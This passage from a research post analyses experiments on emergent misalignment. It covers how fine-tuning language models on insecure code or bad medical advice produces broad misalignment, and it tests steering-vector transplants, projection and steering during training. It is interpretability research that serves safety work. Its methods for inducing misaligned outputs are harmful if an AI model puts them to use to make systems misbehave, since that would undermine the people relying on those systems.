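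This supports the idea that the pretrained model shapes the result, but it also raises a problem for persona vectors. When Li and colleagues instructed the models to be evil, the average correlation was −0.08, compared with −0.75 for fine-tuned models on the same broader set of prompts. An evil prompt and a harmful dataset evidently change the model in different ways, so a vector built from the prompt may miss part of what the dataset does.

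Their comparison of directions also suggests that the data plays a large role. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, while the average for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. The training format explains some of this difference. When they rewrote the medical dataset as code with the same content and trained a Qwen model on it, the cosine between the new and original directions was only 0.46. Rewriting datasets between advice and code also reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

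Response length can also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage*, differences in length between the good and bad examples explained most of why a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately.

### Can a model without the adapter use the direction?

Drake and Eberstadt ran the most direct tests of whether a misalignment direction existed before fine-tuning. They first checked whether the base model's activations, before any instruction tuning, distinguish misaligned answers from aligned ones. A classifier reached an AUC of about 0.89, which means it had about an 89% chance of scoring a random misaligned answer above a random aligned one, compared with 50% for guessing. The AUC ranged from 0.84 to 0.93 across four LoRA seeds.

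That standard is fairly easy to meet, because a model that predicts text well will represent many differences between harmful and harmless answers, whether or not those differences affect its own behavior. The paper also cautions that pretraining data may now include text written by aligned models, so alignment may have influenced a model even before instruction tuning.

The transplant is a harder test, because the direction has to change the receiving model's answers. On average, the misalignment direction produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Larger samples from one seed show the effect more clearly. A direction from the LoRA-trained instruct model produced 71 misaligned answers out of 2,000 in the base model, compared with 18 for a random direction and 11 with no steering. The reverse transplant, from a misaligned version of the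 base model to an instruct model trained on secure code, produced 67 misaligned answers out of 2,000, compared with 1 for a random direction.

Neither receiving model had been trained on insecure code, so both must already have had some way to turn the vector into misaligned text. But the experiments with orthogonal steering vectors showed that many different vectors can have the same effect, so the transplant doesn't establish that the LoRA found a direction with a special role in the original model.

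There is also less evidence for a direction from a model trained without an adapter. The direction from full fine-tuning on bad medical advice clearly beat the controls only at the highest strength when transplanted into the base model.

### The prompt-built vector and the instruct model

Drake and Eberstadt built their second vector without an adapter, using Chen and colleagues' procedure on the original instruct model. After filtering, they had 479 evil answers and 996 ethical ones, none of them to the eight usual evaluation questions. The table shows the share of misaligned answers when they added this vector to three models, with a random vector of the same length for comparison.

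| Receiving model | Eight usual questions | Random vector | Twenty other questions | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.9% | 0.9% | 7.5% | 2.6% |
| Original instruct | 11.5% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Instruct with a secure-code LoRA | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The vector worked in all six comparisons, which is good evidence that the model had a usable misalignment direction before fine-tuning. The rows aren't directly comparable because the original instruct model received twice the dose.

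The LoRA-derived vector had no effect in the original instruct model at the same length. Drake and Eberstadt suggest this is because the vector contains components specific to the fine-tuned model that don't correspond to misalignment in the original, but they haven't tested this.

A smaller effective dose could explain some of the difference. The two vectors have a raw cosine of 0.35 to 0.55, so at equal length the LoRA-derived one contains only about half as much of the prompt-built direction. If the instruct model responds only to this shared part, it received about half the dose. But at 1.5 times the length, which would raise the shared part to between 53% and 83% of the dose, the LoRA-derived vector produced only 1% misalignment, and coherence fell to 38%. The rest of the vector seems to damage the answers before the shared part can have much effect.

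One could check this by removing the shared part of the LoRA-derived vector and adding only the remainder to each model. If the remainder still caused misalignment in the base model, the vector would have a second way of causing the behavior.

Even then, we wouldn't know whether the fine-tune-specific content came from LoRA or from training on insecure code. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice could separate the two, because it causes misalignment with and without an adapter. If the direction from LoRA had little effect on the original instruct model but the direction from full fine-tuning had a clear one, the adapter would be the likely source.

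### Removing the direction after training

Adding a vector can cause misalignment through a mechanism that fine-tuning never used, so we also need to know what happens when the direction is removed. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice, then projected out that model's own direction. Doing this in the most effective band of layers roughly halved the misalignment. Doing it at every layer cut the rate from 21.4% to 3.1%, but also made the answers less coherent. Projecting out a random direction had no such effect.

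This model had no adapter, so an adapter can't have supplied the direction, though the data could have. The prompt-built vector would be better evidence that the pretrained model supplied it, but projecting that vector out of the same model did not help. Misalignment rose from 21.0% to 27.3% when the vector was projected out in the most effective band, the last layer. Projecting it out at every layer reduced misalignment to 7.6%, but only 26% of the answers were still coherent prose.

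Li and colleagues found a larger increase in Olmo-3.1-32B. Projecting out the medical model's own direction reduced misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, while projecting out the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. They conclude that there may be no single misalignment direction shared by all datasets. The increase would be more convincing if they had also projected out a random direction as a control.

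A negative component along the direction could explain an increase in misalignment. If an activation's component along a direction is −5, projecting it out adds 5 units along that direction. The medical model may have had a negative component along the insecure-code direction, so that removing it made the model more misaligned. In that case the direction would still affect misalignment, but it wouldn't be the reason the medical model was misaligned.

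### Steering away during training

Drake and Eberstadt found that pushing a model away from the misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice made it more misaligned, though one might expect this to prevent misalignment if the direction causes it. They subtracted the direction from the activations throughout full fine-tuning, stopped subtracting it for the evaluation, and averaged the results over three seeds.

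| Model | No steering | Steering away |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 28.4% |

Steering away from a random direction never raised misalignment above the unsteered rate, and in the larger model it lowered the average to 12.0%.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model fits the medical data best when its activations contain an amount c of the direction. Let u be the amount that the trained weights produce, and s the amount that steering subtracts. Then training aims for

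u − s = c, so u = c + s

Once the steering stops, the model has s more of the direction than it would have had without steering. In discussing an earlier version of this result, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) similarly distinguishes subtracting the direction, which the optimizer can compensate for, from projecting it out. In the calculation above, projection blocks the effect of u on later layers, so increasing the amount of u would not lower the training loss.

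By this account, the experiment shows that the medical loss depends on the direction and that more of the direction makes the model more misaligned. It doesn't show that the direction caused the misalignment in an ordinary run, because a steered model would end up with about s of the direction even if c were close to zero.

The calculation also predicts that a larger s causes more misalignment. In one seed of the 7-billion-parameter model, the misalignment rate rose from 24.0% at s = 0 to 37.8% at s = 2 and 51.2% at s = 4. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the corresponding rates were 22.1%, 33.5% and 31.3%, so either the compensation was incomplete or its effect had leveled off.

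Drake and Eberstadt also tried steering toward the direction during full fine-tuning on insecure code, which normally causes almost no misalignment in this model. The average misalignment rate was 0.50% both with and without steering. They take this as evidence that broad misalignment after full fine-tuning involves more than movement along one direction. But the same calculation gives u = c − s here, so the weights should end up with less of the direction once the steering stops, and we would expect no increase even if a single direction were entirely responsible.

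The medical model provides better evidence against a single cause. Projecting out its direction, in the band of layers where this worked best, still left almost half of the misalignment, and reproducing the full effect took many modes of the weight update. The direction matters, but it seems to be one part of a larger change.

For LoRA on insecure code, a single direction explains more. Drake and Eberstadt projected the misalignment direction out of the activations during training, then evaluated the model without the projection. Across three seeds, misalignment fell from 4.8–5.5% to 0.8–1.6%, while projecting out a random direction left it at 4.4–6.0%. In the seed where they report insecure-code rates for both projections, the model still learned most of the narrow behavior, with 8.0% of its coherent code insecure compared with 10.4% under the random projection.

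These LoRA runs need the direction to become as broadly misaligned as usual. But the direction was extracted from LoRA models trained on the same data, so the result doesn't show whether the model or the adapter supplied it. A better test would be to project out the prompt-built vector during training, since that vector was made without an adapter or insecure code.
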